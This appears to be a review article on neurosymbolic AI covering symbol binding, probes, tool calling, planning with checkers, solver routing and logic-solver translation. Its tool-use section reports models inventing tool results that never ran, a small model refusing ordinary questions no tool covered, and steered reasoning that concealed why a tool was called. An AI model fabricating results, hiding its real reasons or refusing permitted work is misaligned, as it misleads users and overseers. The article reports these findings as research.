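# External and internal neurosymbolic reasoning: symbolic tools called by neural networks and symbolic structure learned inside them

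## Calling a symbolic tool and forming symbols inside a network

In neurosymbolic reasoning, an artificial neural network works with symbols. A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network gives useful outputs. A symbol is a discrete unit, such as a word, a number or a variable name, that explicit rules can combine with others. Networks and symbols come from two separate traditions in artificial intelligence, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the neurosymbolic field as the effort to bring them together.

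A neural network can use symbols in two ways. In the external case, it writes a request to a separate program, such as a calculator, a logic solver or a proof checker, and then reads the program's reply. A person can open that program and read its symbols and rules. In the internal case, training may leave the network with internal numbers that behave like symbols. Nobody put these symbols there on purpose, and researchers have to find out whether they exist.

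### Symbols, variables and the binding problem

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of a larger pattern, called an expression. "Cats chase dogs" is an expression with three symbols. "Chase" names a relation, which holds between two things in a definite order. A rule for this relation might be "if X chases Y, then Y runs from X." X and Y are variables, placeholders that can take different values while the rule stays the same. A binding links a variable to its current value, so here X is bound to cats and Y to dogs. Linguists make the same distinction between a role, such as subject, and its filler, here cats.

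A rule of this sort depends on the form of an expression and ignores what the parts mean. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, gives a standard example. It describes a machine in which one rule turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P. The rule works when P and Q are single letters, and equally well when P is "A or B or C" and Q is "D or E or F".

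Neural networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose that cats is (1, 0, 2), chase is (0, 3, 1) and dogs is (2, 1, 0). The simplest way to represent the sentence "cats chase dogs" is to add the three vectors, which gives (3, 4, 3). But "dogs chase cats" also gives (3, 4, 3), because the order of addition doesn't affect the total. The sum records which words occurred but not who is chasing whom. The binding problem is how a system made of numbers can keep track of which filler goes with which role.

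An obvious repair is to have a separate vector for each word in each role, one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. That is enough for one short sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that it breaks down at two. Take the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. As a set of features it comes to John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient, and the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary comes to exactly the same set. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", restore the difference, but then a system needs about as many basic features as a language has sentences. Even so, it could not tell "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the same claim with cause and effect swapped. The remaining option, they argue, is to give the features parts of their own, and that is symbolic structure again under another name. (Later work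 found arithmetic that does bind, notably tensor product representations, which multiply each filler's vector by a vector for its role before adding.)

### Reading activations and changing them

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each token is assigned a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in the vectors at all positions and outputs revised ones. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which are connection strengths fixed by training. An attention head is a component within a layer that copies information from one position in the text to another. For example, a head at "dogs" might copy information from "chase".

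Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare a transformer's attention mechanism to memory lookup in a conventional computer, because the content at one position can direct attention to another. A transformer therefore does not have to compress a sentence into a single sum. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model keeps roles and fillers separate, and how.

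There are two basic kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers train a probe, a small second model that predicts some property of the input from the first model's activations. If the probe can identify the subject of sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In the second, called an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. For example, they might take the activations that supposedly represent the subject of "cats chase dogs", replace them with the corresponding activations from a sentence whose subject is "foxes", and ask the model who is chasing the dogs. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to foxes and nothing else should change.

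Griffiths and colleagues give the example of "function vectors". Researchers extract one from a model's activations on a handful of examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they inject the vector into the model's activations on an unrelated text, the model starts producing opposites without any instruction in the text to do so.

Probe results call for caution because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn observed, the labels people write beside a network's units do not affect how it runs. If every unit were renamed, the network would still go through the same states. A researcher who writes "subject" next to a pattern of activations has added such a label. A successful probe makes the label reasonable, but an intervention is needed to show that the pattern plays the role the label implies.

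### One multiplication, two routes

Teaching slides from UNC Charlotte break a tool call into steps, which can be illustrated with a calculator and the task 48 × 27. The model's input includes a description of the calculator, with its name and the arguments it needs. The model produces either an answer or a request containing the tool's name and the numbers 48 and 27. If it produces a request, ordinary code outside the model runs the calculator and adds the result, 1,296, to the model's input. The model then continues from there.

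When a model calls a calculator, the symbols are in the request and in the calculator, where anyone can read them. The model chooses the tool and its arguments, and the calculator applies rules of multiplication written by programmers. A request with a missing number returns an error message. But if the model requests 48 × 72 when the user's question requires a different calculation, the calculator still returns 3,456, because it has no access to the question. Some stricter tools, called checkers, take a proposed answer and accept or reject it by fixed rules, as a program that verifies proofs does.

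A second model answers the same question without calling a tool. It receives the digits as tokens, its layers transform them, and it outputs "1296" as the most likely continuation. Any symbols in it are patterns of activation, perhaps including one that represents "the last digit is 6". No one wrote rules for the model to follow; training adjusted its weights until the outputs fitted the data, and several quite different procedures could produce the same correct product. A standard transformer has no component dedicated to rejecting invalid steps, so a faulty intermediate value passes to the next layer like any other, and a wrong answer of 1286 can look as plausible as the right one.

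### Why written-out reasoning is a third thing

A model can also write intermediate steps before its answer, in a chain of thought. To compute 48 × 27, it might write 48 × 20 = 960, 48 × 7 = 336, and 960 + 336 = 1,296. These steps are symbols that a person can read and check, but the rules that lead from one line to the next are still in the model's weights. If the model writes 48 × 7 = 326, it may well add 326 to 960 in the next line. The model might catch the mistake, but no external program checks its steps.

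In *Tools Are All You Need*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a puzzle about three houses in a row, A, B and C, with three owners and three pets. Alice has the cat, the dog is not next door to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and found the correct arrangement, with the cat in A, the bird in B and the dog in C. It then gave a second arrangement, with the dog in A and the cat in B, next door to each other, and stated that only this one met all the conditions. It also wrote that the dog could not be adjacent to house B and must therefore be in house A.

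Kautz then told GPT-4 how to call a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into a formula, and the solver returned the correct arrangement. It could not have returned the bad arrangement, because part of the formula requires that if the cat is in B, the dog is in neither A nor C, and violating that requirement makes the whole formula false. Stronger models write fewer bad steps on puzzles like this, but that improvement does not block the bad steps that remain.

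A system described as using tools may not call any external program. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) describes "cognitive tools" that each package one reasoning operation, all carried out by the language model itself. With these, GPT-4.1 went from 26.7% to 43.3% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, counting one attempt per problem. Because the gain came without an external program, it belongs with written-out reasoning. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke make the same distinction between chain of thought, which uses the model as a self-contained reasoner, and the solver approach, which uses it as a translator into logic and leaves the deduction to a program.

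### From symbol systems to hybrids

The claim that intelligence needs symbols is older than any of these systems. Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The expressions can stand for objects or for processes the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Sufficiency meant that a large enough symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence, and necessity meant that anything with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. The necessity claim bears on the internal route because it predicts that researchers who analyze a generally intelligent neural network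 will find that it is a symbol system.

By the late 1980s many psychologists had taken up connectionism, the modelling of the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against it from what they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller who has memorized a phrase book may be able to say one sentence but not the other, but no native speaker is like that. They argued that the best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. In the kind of network they had in mind, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and activity in the first sets off the second. The unit for A is not part of the unit for "A and B", so the inference depends on a connection that could be missing. A symbolic machine can make every inference of this kind with the single rule "from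 P and Q, write P".

They agreed that a network can implement a symbolic machine, but argued that the symbolic theory would then be the true account of the mind and the network only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one.

Connectionists replied in several ways. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumed networks without structured representations, although researchers had tried many times to build such representations into networks. Others produced working models, though *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. Another reply was that people are less systematic than the argument assumes.

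An older connectionist idea comes close to joining the two routes. According to the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, connectionists of the mid-1980s held that people, being good at patterns but rather poor at logic, write symbols down, work on them in small steps, and with practice come to carry an approximation of the written system in their heads.

Large language models have changed the evidence but have not settled the argument. Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone did not solve the earlier problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. Language models do much better. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a fairly small model from 2019, generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Yet a misspelling or a change in capitalization can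 alter how a model responds to a dangerous request, which looks more like reliance on memorized phrases than on general rules. Griffiths and colleagues think that symbolic systems describe the problem a network has learned to solve, while the network's mechanism approximates the solution by other means. They leave open how close that mechanism is to being symbolic, but expect it to fall somewhere between a plain implementation of symbols and something that doesn't use them at all.

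Engineers, meanwhile, went on combining the two. In 2022 Kautz sorted the combinations into six patterns, which Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, list as follows:

- Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic: symbols go into a network and symbols come out, as in machine translation.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network for help, as when a game-playing program asks one to judge a position.
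- Neuro|Symbolic: a network produces output in a fixed format, and a symbolic stage takes it from there.
- Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro: engineers compile rules or constraints into the training of a network.
- Neuro_{Symbolic}: a fixed symbolic scheme, such as a set of types or a closed vocabulary, constrains what a network can predict.
- Neuro[Symbolic]: the network's own architecture includes explicit steps of symbolic reasoning.

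Kautz's puzzle solver fits the third pattern. Internal symbols that arise in training have no obvious place in the list, because it sorts systems by what their designers built. An ordinary language model fits the first pattern, which does not specify what happens between the input symbols and the output symbols.

### The dispute over the label

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as neurosymbolic. The survey by Mättas and colleagues, which covers work up to mid-2026, applies a strict two-part test. A system must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as a program, a set of logical rules or a proof, and those operations must take a direct part in training or inference, for example by constraining or checking what the network does. Tool calling, document retrieval and reasoning in ordinary language fail by default, and the survey classes them as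 "adjacent context". They pass only if the model outputs something with a formal structure, such as a query or a program, and an explicit procedure then executes or checks it.

Others use the word "neurosymbolic" more broadly. Kautz's page on the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* site describes the subject as equipping large language models with formal reasoning tools. Szeider (2026) uses *Neurosymbolic AI* as the title of a course on language models and solvers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the word to any hybrid in which networks recognize patterns and classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he writes that building a good hybrid is a matter of choosing the right tools for the job.

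The two camps differ less in practice than their wording suggests. A model that searches the web and pastes in what it finds is neurosymbolic only on a loose reading. The call to the satisfiability solver passes even the strict test, because the model writes a formula and a program works on it by fixed rules. The calculator call arguably passes too, since 48 × 27 is a formal expression that a program evaluates. But *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* denies that successes with such tools vindicate symbolic theories of the mind.

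The strict test is harder for the internal route to meet. A pattern of activations that researchers identify as a variable is not an explicit representation, and its operations are known only from experiments. By the survey's standard, a network with learned symbols inside it is just a neural network, however well the symbolic description fits.

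## A model that calls a program, a calculator or a planner

Tool calls are easier to inspect than a network's internal symbols, which researchers have to infer from experiments. Almost every step of a tool call produces text, so anyone can read the request, rerun the program and compare its output with the model's answer. The exception is the decision whether to call a tool, which happens in the model's activations. Many of the failures in recent studies start with that decision.

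### The steps of a call

Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) discuss a school word problem in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*. Allan has 40 cannoli at home and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis." How many corns and cannoli does he have in total? The expected answer is 200.

Suppose that a model can call a Python interpreter, a program that runs code in the Python language. Given the question and a description of the tool, the model can answer directly or write a request, as with the calculator in the UNC Charlotte slides, Bunescu's *Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Here the request would name the interpreter and include a short program:

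```
corn = 2 * 40
cannoli = 40 + 60
corn = corn + (60 - 40)
print(corn + cannoli)
```

The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the program and returns the output, 200. The model can then write its final answer or make another call. For example, after looking up a share price, it might make a second call to compute how many shares a budget will buy.

In an older arrangement called ReAct, the whole loop runs in plain text. Following the prompt, the model writes a thought and an action, and the harness fills in an observation. Model providers have since built the loop into their interfaces, so the model's request arrives as structured data.

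The model therefore does two jobs, which *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) writes as two functions. One turns the question into a call, and the other turns the question, the call and the returned data into an answer. Fixed rules govern only the step between them. Even a perfect interpreter can't repair a bad call or control what the model writes once the output comes back.

### What an interpreter rejects and what it lets through

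If the model misspells a variable, leaves out a bracket or divides by zero, the interpreter stops and returns an error message. The harness can also reject a request before running it, for example if the request names a tool that doesn't exist. Some tools are stricter, such as Sadhu and colleagues' arithmetic evaluator, which accepts only numbers and basic operations and caps exponents at 10,000.

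Rejections like these are common. *StateMirror* (2026) examined about 4,400 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses language models to repair software, and confirmed 9,595 invalid calls, or roughly 8% of all actions. The harness rejected 4,880 of them, and the other 4,715 failed when they ran. Most of the runs had failed at their task, so the rate in successful runs may well be lower.

When a failed call returns an error message, the model can detect the failure and try again. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls failed and how often it completed its tasks. It suggests that error messages may help a model correct its next call. Most models still did worse in runs with errors than in runs without them.

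A program that runs but solves the wrong problem produces no error message. In the cannoli problem, the line that computes the new corn could instead subtract 40 from all 100 cannoli. Allan would then buy 60 corns, and the total would be 240. This program also runs without error. Both small models that Sadhu and colleagues tested gave 240, working in ordinary language. The problem's wording is ambiguous enough that the paper's own account of the intended reading, in which Allan buys 40 − 40 = 0 corns, would give 180. Python can run all three versions, but its rules don't determine which one is correct.

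*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much a valid but wrong request increases wrong final answers. After a model wrote its first call to a simulated calendar, weather, medical or shop tool, the test harness replaced one argument with another that the tool would accept, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where every call in the altered run executed without an error, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

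The same runs show that such mistakes are easy to miss. A panel of three language models judged the answers against a description of each task and found an increase of only 2.5 points. A judge that doesn't have London's temperature can easily accept an answer that gives Manchester's instead.

### Proposing and checking

An interpreter tests whether a program runs. A checker tests whether a proposed answer meets the task's requirements, so a model can keep guessing until an answer passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this method in planning.

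A planning problem specifies a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions. In Blocks World, a standard test, each action moves one block between stacks. In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes a complete plan and a bank of critics checks it. Hard critics check correctness. For Blocks World, the hard critic is VAL, a program that steps through the plan and checks that each action is possible when it is taken and that the last one reaches the goal. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and can themselves be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, a list of every error, or a repair suggested by a partial planner.

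The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so its soundness comes entirely from those critics. It finds a plan only if the language model eventually proposes one that they all accept. Soundness holds only relative to the critic's description of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models help experts write this description. If it omits a rule, VAL will approve plans that break that rule.

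Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a conventional planner can handle a problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computation than the guess-and-check loop. But they argue that the loop also covers problems no planner's input language can express. A trip, for example, has a budget that a program can check and a wish for varied sights that is harder to formalize. On a travel benchmark, the best prompting methods got GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.7%. The loop raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds, but still left most trips unplanned.

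Suppose each proposal has an independent 20% chance of being right, and a sound checker accepts every correct one. The chance that ten proposals are all wrong is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the loop succeeds within ten tries about 89% of the time. In the remaining cases, it returns nothing rather than a wrong answer, because the checker is sound.

Now suppose that the checker also accepts 5% of wrong proposals. On any one try, the chance of accepting a right answer is 20%, and the chance of accepting a wrong one is 5% of 80%, or 4%. Of every 24 acceptances, 4 are wrong, which is one in six. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are right and f is the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is

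(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make it likelier that the system returns something, but they don't make what it returns more reliable. A harder problem, with a lower p, makes it much less reliable:

| Share of proposals that are right | Checker | Right answer within ten tries | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | sound | 89% | 0% | 11% |
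| 20% | accepts 5% of wrong proposals | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 2% | sound | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| 2% | accepts 5% of wrong proposals | 15% | 36% | 49% |

In the last row, about seven in ten accepted answers are wrong, even though the same checker worked tolerably well on the easier problem.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reports that language models that check their own work accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points matched. It did worse when it criticized its own attempts than when it gave only its first answer, because it rejected correct colourings and went on to incorrect ones.

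The independence assumption overstates how much retrying helps. If 20% is an average over problems the model always solves and problems it never solves, ten tries succeed no more often than one. Real cases fall in between. GPT-4 solved about 35% of Blocks World problems on the first try. At that rate, fifteen independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the loop with VAL's feedback reached only 82% within fifteen rounds. The comparison is rough, but feedback should have helped, so the model must have been getting stuck on the same problems. On Mystery Blocks World, the same puzzle with misleading action names, the loop reached only about 10%. VAL was just as reliable there, but the model hardly ever produced a good plan.

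*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) put o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in a loop with sound checkers and found that such models proposed better plans than earlier ones and made better use of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, also did well, reaching 97% in one domain with up to 50 rounds, at a cost of $2.48.

### Taking the decision away from the model

A solver or checker can help only if the model calls it. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and gave it 25 questions each in arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. Exact solvers were available for the first three, but the model had to solve the word problems itself.

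One system was a tool-calling agent, in which the model read each question and wrote a single call. The other used a router to choose the solver before the model did anything. The router reduced each question to a pattern of word types, so that "calculate 4 + 3" became command, number, operator, number. Finite automata, simple machines that step through a fixed set of states as they read, then accepted or rejected the pattern for each category. A learning algorithm built the automata from 40 labelled questions, with Phi-4-mini answering yes-or-no questions about whether a problem belonged to a category. Sorting a new question took less than 0.05 milliseconds and didn't involve the language model.

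The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The token limits are the lengths to which the model could write on a word problem.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned routing, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned routing, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Model writes a Python program | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
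| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

The router scored 98.3% overall and the agent 58.7%, but more than half of that gap comes from word problems, for which neither system had a solver. The router's score on word problems falls from 93% to 12% when the model has only 30 tokens to reason in. The other three categories are a fairer test of the decision to call a solver. The router was always right on these, while the agent averaged about 77% with the same solvers. The agent often did not call the logic engine on logic questions, and it wrote malformed calls on algebra questions.

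So on nearly a quarter of the questions, the agent failed to get a correct answer that the solver would have given. Not all of that loss is due to the decision itself. The router passes the whole question to the solver, whereas the agent has to write the arguments, and the only argument listed for the logic tool was an "answer", which probably made this harder. The agent also had only one call per question.

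The system scored 99.0% even with routing rules that the researchers wrote by hand, so learning the rules wasn't essential. The rules helped because a small model no longer had to choose where each question went. The sorting was also unusually easy, because the questions came from three datasets with very different styles. Sadhu and colleagues note that an oddly phrased question could still go to the wrong place. A general assistant gets questions that mix a story, a sum and a request for advice, and for those the model usually has to make the choice itself.

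### Skipped tools, ignored results and invented calls

Judging how well a model decides when to call a tool requires knowing what it can do without one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran four small open models ten times each on 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. If a model failed a problem even once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem. They then made the calculator available and recorded which problems each model used it on.

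The models wrongly called or skipped the calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems, but their errors differed. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator on 2,085 problems and skipped it on 1,559 of them. Qwen3-8B skipped it on only 140 of the 578 problems where it was needed, but called it on 1,526 where it wasn't. A needless calculator call does little harm, so the Llama model's errors matter more. The standard is also strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten without the calculator still counts as needing it.

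Merely offering a model a tool can make its answers worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions correctly, but only 63.5% when the prompt also offered a related tool that the questions didn't require. One of the models, Flash-Lite, called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, yet its rate of correct answers fell by 76 points. It would have scored well on a test that only counted needless calls. Bunescu noticed something similar in class examples, where Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused ordinary questions because none of its listed tools covered them, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

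A model can also call the right tool and then ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open mathematics models that write and run Python while they reason. In one example, the task was to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its written reasoning. Across four models and four datasets, ignored correct results accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination. To reduce the problem, Xu and colleagues measured how much probability the model had assigned to the code as it wrote it. Above a threshold, the harness inserts an instruction to trust the result, and below it, an instruction to reconsider. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

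Other agents trust tools too much, so increasing trust isn't a general solution. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the data that tools returned. Models that solved 85% to 94% of the problems without tools adopted the corrupted result on 49% to 60% of those they could solve on their own. A model needs some way to tell good results from bad ones, but the tool's output often contains nothing that would help.

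The most troubling failure is when a model reports the result of a tool call that never happened. Gurram found that, depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs ended in a final answer that gave tool results although no tool had run. Much of this was due to the harness, which let a model write an action and a final answer together, then stopped at the final answer without executing the action. The model had in effect filled in the tool's reply itself. A harness that cut off generation after the action would prevent this particular failure. Most of the models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

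Newer models do better when a tool is missing. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often made up tool calls and results as if a database had replied. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, avoided this on 84.8% of test prompts, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model.

Tools that fail without an error message remain a hazard. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* separates failures that a tool signals, such as a timeout, from failures in which the tool reports success but returns empty or corrupted data. This distinction accounted for almost all the variation in how the models behaved. Developers can act on this finding by making tools return an explicit error when they fail.

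### Looking for the decision in activations

If the decision to call a tool forms inside the network, a probe might detect it before the model writes the request. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on two open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

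They then took the average activations from cases that ended in a call, subtracted the average from cases that didn't, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the activations.

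In one case a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without the intervention, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With it, the model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and made that call. The written reasoning fluently supported the call but showed no sign of the intervention that had caused it, so a reader who relied on that reasoning to learn why the model called the tool would have been misled.

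A model's activations also indicate whether it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes for this need scored 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one. At the point where the model chooses its next token, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. In most cases where the model chose wrongly, the need probe was correct. When they used the need probe to force or block the call, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

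The probes don't establish that these models detect when they need a tool but fail to call it. A long multiplication looks harder than a short sum, so a probe could succeed by picking up the length of the expression. The probes predicted the need for a tool less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little clue to their difficulty. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that a separate program could predict the correct tool from the user's request alone about as well as the model's activations could.

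*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the content of a request and the decision to call a tool separately through the layers of Qwen3-8B. A probe could distinguish requests to carry something out from requests to analyse it at layer 1, which is too early for a decision. A clear preference for the token that opens a call appeared only at layer 27, and the largest direct contributions to it came at layers 33 to 35. In between, the network forms an intermediate state, and changing that state redirects the decision. An early probe result may therefore reflect only what the user asked, while changing the intermediate state gives better evidence that something in the activations controls the call.

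### What tool use proves about symbols

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) treats models that run code as a belated success for the neurosymbolic hybrids he has promoted for decades. xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher with tools than without them on a set of very hard exam questions. ChatGPT, apparently without running code, drew a crossword grid in which the down entry it listed as REACT was spelled RCRCT. OpenAI's o3, which could write and run a program, produced valid grids.

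His most famous example is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. In 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the puzzle without code, and the models solved small stacks but failed at around eight disks.

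Marcus concludes that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. But small, steady errors can also cause a sharp breakdown. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it completes three disks in 93% of attempts and eight disks in 8%. The failures also don't show that the models lacked the general rule. Marcus reports that another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write code, and a program for the puzzle has to state the rule. An interpreter can reliably apply that rule 255 times in a row, as eight disks require, while the models couldn't.

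These results are for models from 2025. Marcus returned to the puzzle in 2026 but cited evidence from robots and no new test of language models, which leaves open whether current ones still fail when they have to write out every move. The robot study, by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz at Tufts University, compared vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a hybrid system that included a symbolic planner. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never finished. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

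The difference is large, and a planner is clearly the right tool for this task. But Marcus acknowledges that the designers built the hybrid for the task, and he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task requires. A language model that writes its own planning program comes closer to that, but the Tufts study didn't test one.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* accepts that external symbols are useful but denies that they are the source of intelligence. Its main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered a system that used a language model to guide a search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the system reached silver-medal standard. In 2025, a system that reasoned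 entirely in ordinary language reached gold. The essay attributes the improvement to removing the strict symbolic structure.

The 2025 result shows that searching in a formal language isn't necessary for a gold-medal performance. It can't show that dropping Lean caused the improvement, because the two systems were a year apart and used different language models. Dropping Lean also removed an automatic check, a drawback the medals don't reflect. Lean would have rejected an invalid step in 2024, but a proof in ordinary language needs a competent reader to find one. Marcus counts the 2024 system among the successes of neurosymbolic AI.

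Both sides expect models to do better with symbolic tools on some problems, and neither thinks the tools are enough alone. They disagree about whether the network or the tools contribute more, and the experiments on planning suggest that the answer varies with the task. On Mystery Blocks World, the system failed about nine times in ten even with a perfect checker, because it lacked good proposals to check. On the Raspberry Pi, the solvers did nearly all the work on arithmetic, algebra and logic, and the network mostly hindered them.

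Research mathematics looks more like the first case. The essay's most recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. It had been open for almost 90 years when a language model found a counterexample. The counterexample fits in a social media post, and a computer algebra program can confirm it by routine calculation. Such programs had existed for decades, but nobody had given them the right polynomials to check.

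## A model that translates a problem for a logic solver

A logic solver works on formulas, so in the systems described here, a language model first translates the English problem into formulas. The solver can establish that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but it cannot check that the translation is accurate, because it never receives the English.

A proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises by the rules of the logic. A translation into a formal language, called a formalization, is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original. Most of the problems with these systems occur when the solver produces a valid proof from an unfaithful formalization.

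### From English to a verdict

The usual arrangement dates from 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver works on the translation, and an interpreter turns the solver's output back into English. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar system built around Prover9, a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic. This logic has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and quantifiers such as "for every x".

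Take a short problem: "Every nurse on the ward is vaccinated. Kim works on the ward. Is Kim vaccinated?" A faithful translation looks like this:

```
For every x: if Nurse(x) and WorksOnWard(x), then Vaccinated(x)
WorksOnWard(Kim)
Question: Vaccinated(Kim)?
```

Z3, a Microsoft solver that Logic-LM used for law-school admission questions, looks for a situation in which every formula in a set is true. To find out whether Kim must be vaccinated, the system adds "Kim is not vaccinated" to the premises and runs the solver. If no situation fit, Kim would have to be vaccinated, but the solver finds one in which Kim is an unvaccinated cleaner. The system then tries "Kim is vaccinated" instead, and the solver finds a situation that fits that too. Neither statement follows from the premises, so the verdict is "uncertain".

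Small changes to the translation produce a different verdict:

| Translation | Could Kim be unvaccinated? | Could Kim be vaccinated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | yes | yes | uncertain |
| Adds "Kim is a nurse" | no | yes | true |
| Leaves "nurse" out of the rule | no | yes | true |

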